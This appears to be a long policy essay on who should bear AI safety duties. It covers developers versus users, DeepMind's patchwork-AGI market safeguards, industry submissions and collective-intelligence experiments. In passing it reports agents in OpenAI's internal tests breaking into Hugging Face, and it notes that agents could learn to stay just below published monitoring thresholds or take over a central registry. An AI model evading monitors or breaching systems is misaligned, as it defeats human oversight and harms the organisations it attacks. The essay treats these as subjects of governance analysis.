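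Narayanan and Kapoor apply the argument mainly to misuse, and less strongly to accidents. They accept that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful whatever anyone does with them, and that developers should train models to refuse to produce them. They still see a use for red-teaming but would change its purpose. Since any model can be misused, they write, testers should find out what attackers will soon be able to do and warn the people who must defend against it. They say outsiders should lead this work, because a developer has little reason to look for a danger that it can't fix.

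Narayanan and Kapoor also want anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. A model has to judge each request as it arrives, while its host can look back over hundreds of requests from the same account and, sometimes, at the attack that followed. The host may therefore be able to detect misuse that the model can't. When a frontier company hosts its own model for customers, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, these standards would apply to the developer, so the claim that safety is not a model property is compatible with substantial duties on developers. Narayanan and Kapoor add that developers have a moral duty to bear some of the costs of misuse, since they profit from beneficial uses, but that the law has no way to make them do so.

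Mythos Preview fits this distinction well. A request to search an operating system for flaws looks much the same from the system's maintainers as from a criminal, so training the model to refuse would have stopped both. Anthropic avoided this problem by choosing who could use the model. The case fits less well with the 2024 essay's estimate that open models add little risk in automated searches for software flaws. According to the Internet Governance Project, Mythos Preview searched the code of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for under $20,000 and found a 27-year-old flaw.

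The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe replied to the essay with *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024). O'Keefe argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the place where people use it, and that blanket statements ruling out either kind are unhelpful. This seems right, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede much of it in their own exceptions.

Narayanan and Kapoor's longer essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), distinguishes duties more sharply. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society over decades as people learned to use them. They think regulators are right to emphasise the use of AI over its development, but they make an exception for transparency. They support transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, reporting of harmful incidents, and legal protection for whistleblowers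 and outside researchers. They oppose licences for building powerful AI and bans on open-weight models, and class both as "nonproliferation", the attempt to limit who can obtain powerful AI.

They argue partly from the dispersal premise that the necessary knowledge is already widespread. Because training also keeps getting cheaper, they say, a government that wanted to keep powerful AI in a few hands would need ever harsher measures. They also argue that relying on a few approved models would make society more fragile. If thousands of applications share those models, one flaw exposes them all, much as computer worms spread through the many machines that ran Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They would rather invest in resilience, which is society's capacity to absorb harm and recover.

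Another part is their judgement that catastrophic misalignment is by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They reason that an organisation would see a system perform reliably on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. This assumes that the danger begins when organisations adopt a system. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were in OpenAI's internal tests, so no customer had the chance to try them on minor tasks first. When harm arises during internal testing, only people at the developer are in a position to act early.

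In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), also for the Knight Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan set out three signs that a measure is extraordinary: it restricts people before any harm has occurred, it burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or it bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these apply, the stronger the justification a government needs. They rank voluntary pre-release evaluation low on this scale and think it could give defenders time to prepare if done well. They also list transparency, auditing and protection for safety research as points on which both camps agree. But they estimate that nonproliferation gains a few months at most, because open-weight models are so close behind the best closed ones.

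This narrows their dispute with supporters of frontier oversight. Both sides want someone to test models and warn defenders about what is coming, but they disagree over whether a government should force a developer to delay release. The value of a delay depends on what defenders can do with it. When Anthropic announced its restricted release, fewer than 1% of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found had been patched. Supporters of compulsory delay can argue that defenders clearly needed longer, while Kapoor and Narayanan can argue that too few people were available to make and check repairs, which a law about model releases would not fix.

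### Patchwork AGI

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), the DeepMind group of Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues observes that most work on AI safety assumes a single powerful system, built by one institution that can test and correct it. They challenge this assumption with the patchwork AGI hypothesis. To produce a financial report, one agent might ask a second to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse the trends, then write the report itself. Together, the agents can do a financial analysis that none of them could do alone. If enough such groups could find and hire one another, the network might amount to an AGI.

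Tomašev and colleagues cite Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services model (2019) as a precursor. Drexler argued that superintelligent capabilities were more likely to come from many coordinated services, each built for a bounded task, than from one all-purpose agent. They add an economic reason. A frontier model costs too much for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper specialized models and need ways to combine them. Shared protocols make this easier by letting agents exchange messages and use one another's tools.

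One of their supporting facts is out of date. They wrote that most models could manage software tasks that would take a skilled person less than three hours. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models now complete tasks of up to 27 hours about half the time. As single agents become more capable, a network becomes less likely to reach general intelligence well before any of them does. The argument from cost still gives businesses a reason to build networks.

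A patchwork AGI might have no clear moment of arrival. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for a network that routinely solves problems none of its members can solve, across a wide enough range of mental work. Observers could track the hardest tasks that teams of agents complete, measure how often new combinations of agents produce new abilities, and map which agents communicate with each other. A stable cluster that exchanges a lot of information might be turning into what they call an "intelligence core". The change could be gradual, or it could come quickly after someone introduced a better program for dividing up tasks.

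*Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026), a mathematical study, describes how a population of agents might suddenly become coordinated. In its model, a platform's operator can cause this just by improving how messages travel between agents. The agents themselves don't change, so testing them individually would miss the shift. But even strong orchestration has no effect if the agents' own capacity is too low. The operator controls most of the other conditions. If real networks behave like this, a regulator would want to know about both the platform and the models that the agents run on.

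### Four layers of defence

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection, reasoning that one layer is unlikely to fail at the same time as all the others. Many of the measures are still ideas that nobody has fully developed in practice.

They begin with the design of the market in which agents trade. It would be a sandbox separated from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure, with monitored gates for whatever passes in or out. Each agent would have an unforgeable identity tied to a legal owner. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop trading when warning indicators crossed a threshold, as they do on stock exchanges in a crash. Agents might have to deposit a bond before taking on risky work and lose it if they behaved maliciously.

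The market would also charge agents for harm they do to others. *Institutional AI* (2026), which develops the same approach, gives the underlying game theory. Let u_i be agent i's payoff and W the sum of all agents' payoffs. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no agent can gain by changing its own choice alone. In many games, another set of choices has a higher W than the equilibrium but is unstable, because at least one agent would gain by departing from it.

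Suppose eleven agents share a database, and any agent can save itself 3 units of effort by filling it with unchecked summaries, which gives each of the other ten 1 unit of extra work. Each agent is better off doing this, whatever the others do. But if all eleven do it, each saves 3 units and does 10 extra, ending up 7 units worse off than if none had. A fee equivalent to more than 3 units of effort would make every agent better off not doing it. Tomašev and colleagues propose a fee much like this for agents that write redundant data into a shared store. To charge it, someone has to run the store, see which agent wrote what, and collect the fee from an identifiable owner.

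Each agent would also have to meet baseline standards before entering the market. Tomašev and colleagues write that agents and other components "must all be individually aligned", in addition to any incentives that the market provides. An agent would need certified resistance to attack, a reliable way for authorised people to shut it down, its own containment, and records that others can audit. Certifiers would retest it periodically as their methods improved. This directly contradicts the unit step, because the researchers who make the most detailed case that general intelligence may belong to the network also want every part of it checked.

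The next layer is active monitoring. Certified human overseers, independent of the market's participants, would have the power to investigate and intervene, and would use software to follow interactions too fast for people to track. Some warning thresholds would stay secret, because agents could learn to operate just below a published one. Red teams would attack whole groups of agents as well as single ones, and investigators would have tools to identify which agent's decision led to a failure.

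The last layer in Tomašev and colleagues' proposal is the law, which would operate outside the market. They think courts could treat a collective of agents somewhat like a corporation, which is liable as a single entity for what its employees do together. They also want disclosure of incidents and capability tests, insurance priced by risk, limits on how much computing power one group can accumulate, and international coordination. They would keep all testing of individual systems and add these requirements to it.

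The researchers then suggest that a multi-agent system may prove "a more governable substrate" than a single AGI. What happens inside a large neural network is hard to interpret, whereas messages and payments between agents pass through channels where others can record, tax or block them. This applies only to a market designed with such channels. Agents that meet on the open internet may leave no common record. The researchers also acknowledge that isolation involves a trade-off, because agents are valuable only if they can affect the outside world, and every gate that lets them do so is a possible escape route.

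Mueller and the DeepMind group are therefore thinking about different ecosystems. Mueller considers the existing one, which grew without a plan, and asks who could control it. Tomašev and colleagues imagine one that registers agents as they enter. If owners can run uncertified agents elsewhere at no disadvantage, only the conscientious will apply for certificates, and Mueller's pessimism is justified. But if banks, cloud companies and large customers refuse to deal with uncertified agents, certification could work without anyone controlling all of computing. Card networks already do something similar by requiring shops that accept their cards to follow security rules.

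That solution concentrates power in whoever runs the registry. Tomašev and colleagues admit that their plan needs some central infrastructure, and that powerful people, or the patchwork AGI itself, might take control of it and disable the safeguards or turn them against others. Mueller has long objected to this kind of centralised control. A frontier company would be an obvious candidate to run such a market, and could then be certifying agents built on its own models.

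Later work from the same laboratory gives a reason not to focus on networks alone. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning a system more capable than large organisations of people. The routes are more computing power and data, new kinds of algorithm, AI that speeds up AI research, and coordination among many agents. They expect progress on several routes at once, with advances on one helping the others. A developer could pursue any of them inside its own data centres, long before an agent applied to enter a market.

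## Policy submissions and industry essays: what the texts claim and request

Companies, trade groups and think tanks write to governments because they want something, so their texts are a better guide than academic papers to which duties people hope to remove. Academics can describe AI as an ecosystem without asking legislators for anything.

Three US government inquiries drew many such requests. In early 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, asked about open-weight models. In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked what a national AI Action Plan should contain, and that September it asked which existing rules hinder AI. NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, has published 10,068 answers to the February inquiry.

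### A sample of thirteen texts

The thirteen texts in the table below are not a random sample, so they can't show how common any view is. The selection favours texts that take a clear position on where legal duties should fall, and it covers several kinds of author. Most of the texts oppose rules on model development.

Five of the texts are policy submissions. Google's response to the February inquiry (2025) sets out what the company wanted from the Action Plan. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm, answered the same inquiry, and *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025) summarises what it asked for. TechNet, a trade group of more than 100 companies, answered the September inquiry with *Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, answered it with *Comments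 of the International Center for Law & Economics* (Fruits, Sperry and Stout, 2025). The think tank had already written to the NTIA in *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (Stout, 2024).

Five of the texts are essays or posts. a16z published two of them, *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025) and the later, milder *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, criticised pre-release testing in a Fortune commentary, *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* (2026). Willison (2024) quotes Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research company Answer.AI, arguing against the California bill that the governor later vetoed. Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, wrote a post on X that New Savanna reproduced in full in *AGI considered as a collection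 of complex "things"* (2025).

The sample also includes Nvidia's open letter defending open-weight models, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Two more texts come from the other side. The first is Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, by Dean Ball, who later co-wrote the Carnegie paper on regulating companies. The second is testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, available on openparliament.ca, by Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, a company that advises governments on AI risk.

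| Text | Premises | Evidence | Duty to remove or move | Offered instead | Author's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Use | Developers often can't see how customers use a model | Liability for customers' misuse; state frontier laws | Voluntary testing of the most capable systems; documents for deployers | Frontier developer |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | Use | History of computing; costs for start-ups | Rules on model development | Existing law, with any gaps filled | Investor in AI start-ups |
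| TechNet | Use (implied) | Reach of existing law | State frontier laws, until federal standards exist | Existing law; supervised trials; national testing standards | Trade group for technology companies |
| Fruits and colleagues | Use (implied) | Commercial spaceflight; cost of state privacy laws | State rules on model design, training and validation | Existing law; pilot programmes | Think tank with corporate funders on both sides |
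| Stout | Use | Variety of AI; Google's repair of Gemini | Rules based on how developers build or release models | Rules for specific fields and harms | Same think tank |
| Perault | Use | Hammers; internet protocols | Rules on model development | Existing law; training for prosecutors | Investor in AI start-ups |
| a16z | Use | Reach of existing law | State rules on model development | Federal capability tests; basic disclosures | Investor in AI start-ups |
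| Stoica | System, use | New tools and settings after a test | Reliance on pre-release certification | Continuous evaluation, with earlier tests as a baseline | Co-founder of AI companies, including one that evaluates models |
| Howard, in Willison | Use | Browsers, calculators, word processors | Liability for makers of general-purpose tools | Rules for high-risk applications | Co-founder of an AI research company |
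| Krier, in New Savanna | Collective, system, use | Markets and bureaucracies | A single regulator for "Intelligence" | Attention to separate markets and products; continued model testing | Employee of a frontier developer |
| Open letter, from Nvidia | Dispersal, as a goal | Open-source software | "Premature restrictions" on open models | Public computing power, datasets and evaluation tools | Chip sellers, open-weight developers and their customers |
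| Ball, in Hyperdimensional | Rejects use-only rules | Breadth of use-based rules | None; accepts frontier reporting | Deregulation in other sectors | Policy researcher |
| Harris, on openparliament.ca | Rejects use-only rules for extreme risks | Countless uses of ChatGPT | None | Rules on both models and uses | Co-founder of a risk consultancy |

The use premise appears in ten of the thirteen rows and the collective premise in one. The sample contains two claims that are easy to confuse. The weak claim is that lawmakers should regulate the use of AI because harm happens there and existing law already covers it. The strong claim is that lawmakers can't sensibly regulate models because intelligence isn't located in them. None of the five submissions relies on the strong claim. Only Krier comes close to making it, in a post that makes no request of legislators.

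### Hammers and internet protocols

Perault's essay is the clearest statement of the weak claim, and its argument does not depend on whether intelligence belongs to groups. He writes that governments have long regulated how people use a technology, not how engineers make it. If someone attacks a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker, not the hammer's maker. Congress likewise put no burdens on TCP/IP, the protocol that carries data across the internet, but people who used a website to break the law were still accountable. Perault concludes that legislators should enforce the laws against fraud, discrimination and deception, and perhaps train prosecutors to handle cases that involve AI.

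The history is selective. When governments approve aircraft designs and new drugs, they regulate how companies make things. Even computers are a doubtful example, although Ramaswamy and colleagues use them too. The Federal Communications Commission limits how much radio interference a computer may cause, and manufacturers must show that a computer meets the limit before they sell it. A hammer maker is also liable if a badly attached head flies off.

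The protocol comparison fails because TCP/IP is a published specification, so an engineer can read what it does. A frontier model is closer to a new drug, in that its developer may discover some of its abilities only by testing it, or only after release.

Perault also argues that rules on development would leave consumers with fewer companies to choose from, because a large company can assign dozens of lawyers to a complicated statute while a start-up may have none. This is a fair objection to rules that cover every model, but a weak one to a rule that starts at 10^26 training operations or $1 billion of annual research spending. Few start-ups come near either figure, and one that did could afford a lawyer. Perault also writes that training a competitive model takes massive computing resources, expensive talent and infrastructure, which is hard to reconcile with the dispersal premise.

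Enforcement after the fact also works badly for the largest harms. The threat of a lawsuit may deter a lender from discriminating, and damages can compensate the borrower. But someone who releases a pathogen may not care about the law and could never pay for the harm. Supporters of frontier oversight mostly worry about harms of this kind.

Howard starts from a similar comparison. He argues that no developer can guarantee that nobody will misuse a general tool, so liability would leave such tools to big companies with well-funded legal teams. He would instead regulate AI in health care, criminal justice and critical infrastructure. The hospital with the medication assistant would therefore get new duties under Howard's plan but keep its existing ones under Perault's, although both plans can be described as "regulating use".

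The firm's later roadmap moves some way towards frontier oversight. a16z suggests that a federal office could test models for national-security dangers, including help with biological attacks and the ability to evade human control. Developers of base models would also have to disclose who built the model, its release date, the period its training data covers, its intended uses, the languages it supports and its terms of use. Less powerful models would be exempt. These disclosures would help a customer choose a product, but they omit most of what a safety regulator would want to know, including test results, incidents and the security of the weights.

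### The case for waiting

Fruits and colleagues argue mainly from the economic concept of option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until better information arrives. They argue that a government may be stuck with a rule it writes too early and can write a better one if it waits. They call this waiting "strategic forbearance".

A simple calculation shows when the argument works. Suppose a rule costs C and nobody can recover the cost. Let q be the chance that the rule will turn out to be necessary. A government that acts now pays C. One that waits until it knows pays C only if the rule proves necessary, an expected cost of qC. But in the meantime it risks a harm of size H, with probability p, that the rule would have prevented. Waiting is better if

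pH + qC < C, or equivalently pH < (1 − q)C.

If a hypothetical rule costs $1 billion and has an even chance of being necessary, waiting saves $500 million on average. A 1% chance of a $10 billion accident in the meantime is an expected loss of $100 million, so the government should wait. If the accident would cost $100 billion, the expected loss is $1 billion, and the government should act. Option value therefore favours delay more for ordinary harms than for catastrophic ones, which are the main reason people proposed frontier rules.

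Fruits and colleagues cite a 1974 article on environmental preservation by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher for the idea of option value. In that article, development was the irreversible step. Builders can dam a valley later but can't easily restore it, so uncertainty was a reason to hold them back. Fruits and colleagues instead treat regulation as the irreversible step. They have some grounds for this, since old telecommunications rules delayed digital networks and mobile phones, but Congress can repeal a statute, and nobody can recall model weights once they are published.

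The texts' best example is commercial spaceflight. In 2004 Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration for eight years from regulating the safety of people aboard commercial spacecraft, unless a serious incident occurred, and later laws extended the ban several times. Companies had to tell passengers about the risks in writing and get their consent. The industry grew, and the agency collected flight data for later standards.

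The comparison supports more oversight of AI than Fruits and colleagues request. Throughout those years, as they point out, the agency still licensed launches, investigated accidents and enforced safety standards that protected the public. Unlike the passengers, people on the ground had not agreed to the danger. An equivalent policy for AI might postpone detailed rules on model design, but it would license each frontier release and investigate incidents, which is more than California's law does.

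Fruits and colleagues ask Congress to override state laws on the design, development, training and validation of models, including testing, while leaving states their general laws on matters such as consumer protection. This is narrower than a general exemption but still substantial. TechNet wants a moratorium on state laws about frontier development until a federal framework exists, and Google also wants federal law to displace state rules on frontier models. It is reasonable to want a single national standard, and TechNet does call for national standards on testing. But if Congress cancelled the state laws first and took years to agree on a replacement, the developers' duties would lapse in the meantime.

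To show that premature rules are costly, Fruits and colleagues cite an estimate that differing state privacy laws could cost businesses more than $1 trillion over ten years. But privacy laws apply to far more businesses, most of them ordinary ones, than a frontier AI statute, which might cover ten.

Stout's 2024 submission adds an argument from incentives. A developer whose chatbot revealed how to build a weapon would treat this as a bug, he writes, and hurry to fix it. He cites Google's Gemini, which produced historically inaccurate pictures of people in early 2024. Google apologised and switched the feature off, which it could do because it ran the model on its own machines. But the NTIA had asked about models that anyone can download, and developers can't switch off a feature in copies that people have already downloaded.

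### Responsibility along the chain

Google's submission deals most directly with who should hold which duty, a question already debated in Europe. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, attached its heaviest duties to systems with a high-risk purpose, such as screening job applicants. A general-purpose model has no fixed purpose, so legislators had to decide whether its developer should share those duties. Time magazine reported in 2023 that Google and Microsoft had argued that the burden should fall on companies that chose a high-risk use, and that OpenAI had told officials GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. Late that year, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of the underlying models regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The final Act instead gave those developers legal duties.

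In its 2025 submission to the White House, Google writes that whoever has the most control over a step in the life of an AI system should be responsible and liable for that step. It reasons that a developer often can't see what a customer does with a model, and that the customer is usually better placed to manage and monitor the risks. This seems right in the hospital example, where the start-up connected the assistant to the ordering software and the hospital decided whether a pharmacist would check the orders.

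Under Google's own test, developers are responsible for how they train a model, how well they protect its weights and whether they release it, because nobody else controls those steps.

Google then makes an exception that the principle doesn't support: "Nor should developers bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users." Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* observes that this would cover someone who used a future Gemini model to create a new pathogen. The developer might have released that model without safeguards even though its own tests showed that it could guide a novice through the work. A rule based on control would then divide responsibility between the customer, who controlled the misuse, and the developer, who controlled the release. Google's exception would put all of it on the customer.

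Under Google's submission, deployers would also depend on developers for documents on matters such as how the developer trained the model and how people can oversee it. Yet Google opposes disclosure mandates that would reveal trade secrets or help attackers, and prefers model cards, the short descriptions that developers already publish voluntarily. Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed account of a safeguard can help people defeat it. But as more responsibility moves to the start-up and the hospital, they need to know more about a model that neither of them trained. Confidential disclosure to a regulator or a customer would address much of Google's objection.

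Google supports government testing of AI models but objects to making it mandatory. It asks the government to develop the ability to evaluate the most capable models for dangers where the government has special expertise, such as biological and nuclear weapons and cyberattacks. A developer would work with its home government on these tests, and other countries would accept the results. Google also thinks governments should generally not put "regulatory checkpoints" on model development.

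TechNet's proposal is a clearer example of shifting responsibility from developers to users. It wants the Food and Drug Administration to recognise that licensed clinicians are ultimately responsible for treatment decisions, even when they use AI. This preserves a familiar standard of care, and doctors should question strange recommendations. But if a model recommended the wrong dose because of a hidden flaw, the doctor would be held responsible for a problem that only the developer had a realistic chance of finding.

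### When a test goes out of date

Stoica gives better reasons than Perault for doubting rules on models. He uses the system premise to argue that a certificate can't cover tools built after it was issued, or settings that no tester imagined. This is a strong objection to relying on a single test.

Stoica's main comparison is weaker. He argues that we shouldn't regulate AI for what it might do, because we don't lock people up for being capable of crime. But a test is more like a driving exam than a prison sentence, and Stoica himself mentions that society requires baseline qualifications of drivers and doctors before it judges them by results.

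He proposes much more oversight than his title suggests. Independent evaluators would continuously assess systems in use, and tests before release would "serve as a baseline". Duties would grow with a system's impact, autonomy and exposure to the public, and companies that disclosed and repaired faults in good faith would get some legal protection. Continuous evaluation could catch problems that emerge when the start-up adds a tool to its hospital assistant. The evaluation would start too late for accidents inside the developer's laboratory, unless the evaluators began their work there.

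### The strong claim

In his post, Krier borrows Danzig's comparison of AI with markets and bureaucracies. He therefore thinks AGI will be a collection of models, products and systems that work alongside existing institutions and are shaped by customers' needs and budgets, rather than a single machine pursuing its own goals in isolation. He thinks safety researchers who imagine such a machine mistakenly look for human-like intentions rather than incentives, and policymakers who imagine one mistakenly favor one big agency rather than looking at different markets and products.

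Krier then makes an argument very close to the unit step. He writes that nobody can have a single regulator for the economy, and that "you won't be able to have one for 'Intelligence' either".

This is true, but a frontier regulator would not govern intelligence in general, just as a bank regulator does not govern the economy. Even the Food and Drug Administration, Krier's example of the agency that policymakers wrongly turn to, checks specific companies' products.

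Krier, who states the strong claim more fully than anyone else in the sample, immediately adds that models still matter and that people should test, evaluate and understand them better. He says only that the debate puts too much weight on them. He is also one of the researchers behind *Distributional AGI Safety*, the DeepMind proposal that would require agents to meet safety standards individually.

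Krier's other posts state the collective premise without proposing a policy. In September 2025, according to New Savanna (2025), he predicted that AGI would probably be "a distributed ecosystem of different models" from many companies and states. In a later post, reprinted on economist Tyler Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution as *Séb Krier* (2025), he wrote that most innovations come from cooperation and competition and seldom from a lone genius. He also expected products to deliver most of AI's value, and wanted researchers to study the rules that govern how agents interact. But he added that smarter agents are better for the group. Hartley, in *AGI as Distributed Intelligence*, likewise expects many specialised AIs that together amount to general intelligence, much as humanity knows more than any one person does.

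*Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right* uses Krier's December post to illustrate what it calls a flaw in many economic accounts of AI. The title points to a real difficulty with such accounts, since the two halves of a brain work together without a market between them, and a company could likewise train its agents to work as parts of one system. An observer would then see many agents, but one developer would have made the decisions that shaped them all.

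### Dispersal as a goal

The open-weights letter appeared on 24 July 2026, when the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models. The Beijing company Moonshot AI had just released Kimi K3, which anyone could download and which rivalled the best American models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared a version of the letter with 25 signatories on X, although Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft with organising it. Microsoft's copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) listed more than 270 organisations by 3 August.

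The signatories write that people will judge American leadership by the country's open ecosystem, not by a single frontier model. This resembles the distributed intelligence framing, but it concerns who gets to build and sell AI. The letter contains no theory of collective intelligence and doesn't treat advanced AI as already dispersed. The signatories warn that a few closed providers could control a critical technology, and they want policy to keep "the frontier plural". That concern is inconsistent with telling regulators that there are too many frontier developers to oversee.

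Their safety argument is that more people can find and repair flaws in an open model, and that defenders need tools as good as the attackers'. They also acknowledge that a developer loses control of weights after releasing them, and that modified copies are hard to trace or reverse. That is a reason to test an open model with special care before release. The letter does not call for compulsory testing. It opposes "premature restrictions" but does not specify whether a compulsory test would count as one.

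Firms that sell decentralised computing, which are further from the frontier, make a similar request. Hyperbolic, which runs a decentralised network of AI chips, wrote to David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, that more than two billion personal computers sit idle for at least 19 hours a day, and asked the government to champion such networks. The Digital Chamber, a trade group for the blockchain industry, wants rules that support open and decentralised innovation, and CIRAT (2025) asked the science office for a decentralised computing marketplace and an open training network. These requests are better evidence that people want dispersal than that it has happened, because idle home computers are far from a working substitute for a frontier data centre, and companies that already had such a substitute would have less need for the government to champion it.

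### The case against use-only rules

Ball objects to use-only rules even though he supports a good deal of deregulation. He endorses a set of theses by Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Hammond accepts the reporting duties that President Biden's executive order placed on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and calls for broad deregulation elsewhere so that AI can spread. He also warns that rules based on use or risk may sound friendlier to business but often cover far more companies. A frontier rule may bind ten companies, while a rule on AI in hiring, lending and medicine reaches every employer, bank and hospital that adopts AI, so someone who wants as little regulation as possible could reasonably choose the frontier rule.

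Harris told the Canadian committee that nobody can list all the uses of a system like ChatGPT, so a legislature that tries to regulate them individually will always be behind. He limits the point to the more extreme risks, some of which "irreducibly, come from the model", and thinks governments should handle those as well as risky uses. EPIC (2025), a privacy organisation, objected to the September inquiry itself, asking the science office to withdraw its questions about rules that hold AI back and to concentrate on the harm that AI already does.

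### What the authors' interests explain

Almost everyone in the sample who opposes rules on developers would benefit if there were none, or has funders or investments that would. These interests suggest which claims to check first, but they don't refute the claims. A company that builds models knows things about development that a legislator doesn't, and Google may be right about deployers even though it would save money if legislators agreed.

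Forlini's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) describes the interests behind the open-weights letter. Nvidia sells the chips on which people run open models. Replit builds products on other companies' models and likes cheaper suppliers. Tom's Hardware noted that the model developers among the first 25 signatories all published weights already. Google and OpenAI joined within days, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), but their support is harder to explain this way because they sell mostly closed models. Forlini suggests that OpenAI may fear a government that decides which models companies can offer. The administration had effectively forced two Anthropic models off the market in June.

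Stoica has a more specific interest as executive chairman of Arena, which ranks models by asking users to compare their answers and sells evaluation services to AI companies. A law that required continuous, independent evaluation would create demand for Arena's services. His argument about new tools is still sound, but a legislator should ask someone else whether commercial rankings can detect dangerous behaviour.

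Statements against an author's interest deserve extra weight. One is Perault's account of the cost of training a model, which weakens the case that development is too widespread to oversee. Another is the signatories' admission that they can't take back open weights. TechNet complains that export rules define frontier models too broadly, by size and training compute, but it recommends using factors that track the risk of misuse, including computing capacity and capability thresholds. In doing so, the trade group accepts that some properties of a model are a sensible basis for a rule, even though it thinks most AI risks belong under existing law.

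The same scrutiny applies to companies that ask for oversight. Anthropic, which sells closed models, didn't sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a ban on open models but wants stronger safety testing of all models, along with tighter limits on chip exports to China and on the copying of American models. Each of these measures could slow Anthropic's cheaper competitors. The letter claims that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, but Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely. Both sides have money at stake, and neither the letter nor Amodei's reply, as Forlini reports it, includes a measurement that would settle the disagreement.

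## Experiments on where capability and risk come from

Whatever their authors' interests, the collective and system premises make claims that researchers can test. Psychologists did so first, with groups of people.

### Groups of people

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this tendency in a single measure called general intelligence. In "Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups" (2010), Anita Woolley and colleagues asked whether groups have a similar general ability. They divided 699 people into groups of two to five and gave each group tasks such as solving visual puzzles, brainstorming and bargaining over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. A single statistical factor, called c, accounted for a little over 40% of the variation in scores.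 It also predicted how well a group did on a harder task, which was playing checkers against a computer in one study and designing a building in the other.

The members' own test scores predicted much less. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, c had a correlation of about 0.15 with members' average intelligence and 0.19 with the intelligence of the cleverest member. Groups had a higher c when their members shared the talking more equally and were better at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes.

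This would be strong evidence for the collective premise if it held up, but other researchers have disputed it. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson (2017) re-analysed data from these and similar studies and concluded that the evidence for a general factor was weak. They argued that groups that made little effort on any task could alone produce much of the pattern. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017) ran three new studies with 312 people and found that members' individual intelligence accounted for around 80% of the differences between groups. Equal turn-taking made no reliable difference. Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues (2021) then pooled 22 studies of 1,356 groups, found the factor again, and reported that how members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill did. That analysis isn't an independent check, because Woolley took part in it.

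Some groups probably perform consistently better than others, but psychologists still disagree about how much of this comes from the members. The samples may explain part of the disagreement. If everyone in a study has similar ability, ability can't explain much of the difference between groups, however important it is in general. Skill at reading emotions, one of the best predictors of c in the original study, is also a trait of individuals, so an employer who wanted a more intelligent team would still have a reason to test the applicants.

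### A debate inside one model

Evans and colleagues also apply the collective premise to the inside of a model, claiming that internal debate helps some models reason. Two of them helped run the experiments behind this claim, which are described in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026). The experiments compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with ordinary chat models from the same families. A reasoning model writes out a long train of thought before it answers, which it learns to do through training that rewards correct answers.

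The researchers collected models' reasoning on 8,262 problems and had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, mark four features of conversation in it: questions that the text went on to answer, shifts of perspective, clashes between views and attempts to reconcile them. On the same problems, and after controlling for length, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning contained questions and answers about 35 percentage points more often than its ordinary counterpart's, and shifts of perspective about 21 points more often. In one chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1 stopped partway through its reasoning to point out that it had the wrong molecule, while the ordinary model continued without interruption to a wrong answer.

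To check Gemini's marking, the researchers gave it transcripts of 1,196 human debates without the speakers' names. Its estimates of the number of speakers closely tracked the true numbers, and it assigned 82% of the words to the right person in debates between two people and 69% in debates between four. This is good evidence that Gemini can tell real speakers apart, but weaker evidence that the "voices" in a model's reasoning are distinct perspectives rather than changes of tone, because that reasoning has no true number of speakers to compare Gemini's estimates with.

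The researchers then intervened in a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1, without changing its weights or tools. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into thousands of separate features, to select a feature that is active around words such as "Oh!" in conversations. They tested the model on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Over 1,024 puzzles, strengthening the feature raised the model's accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, while suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

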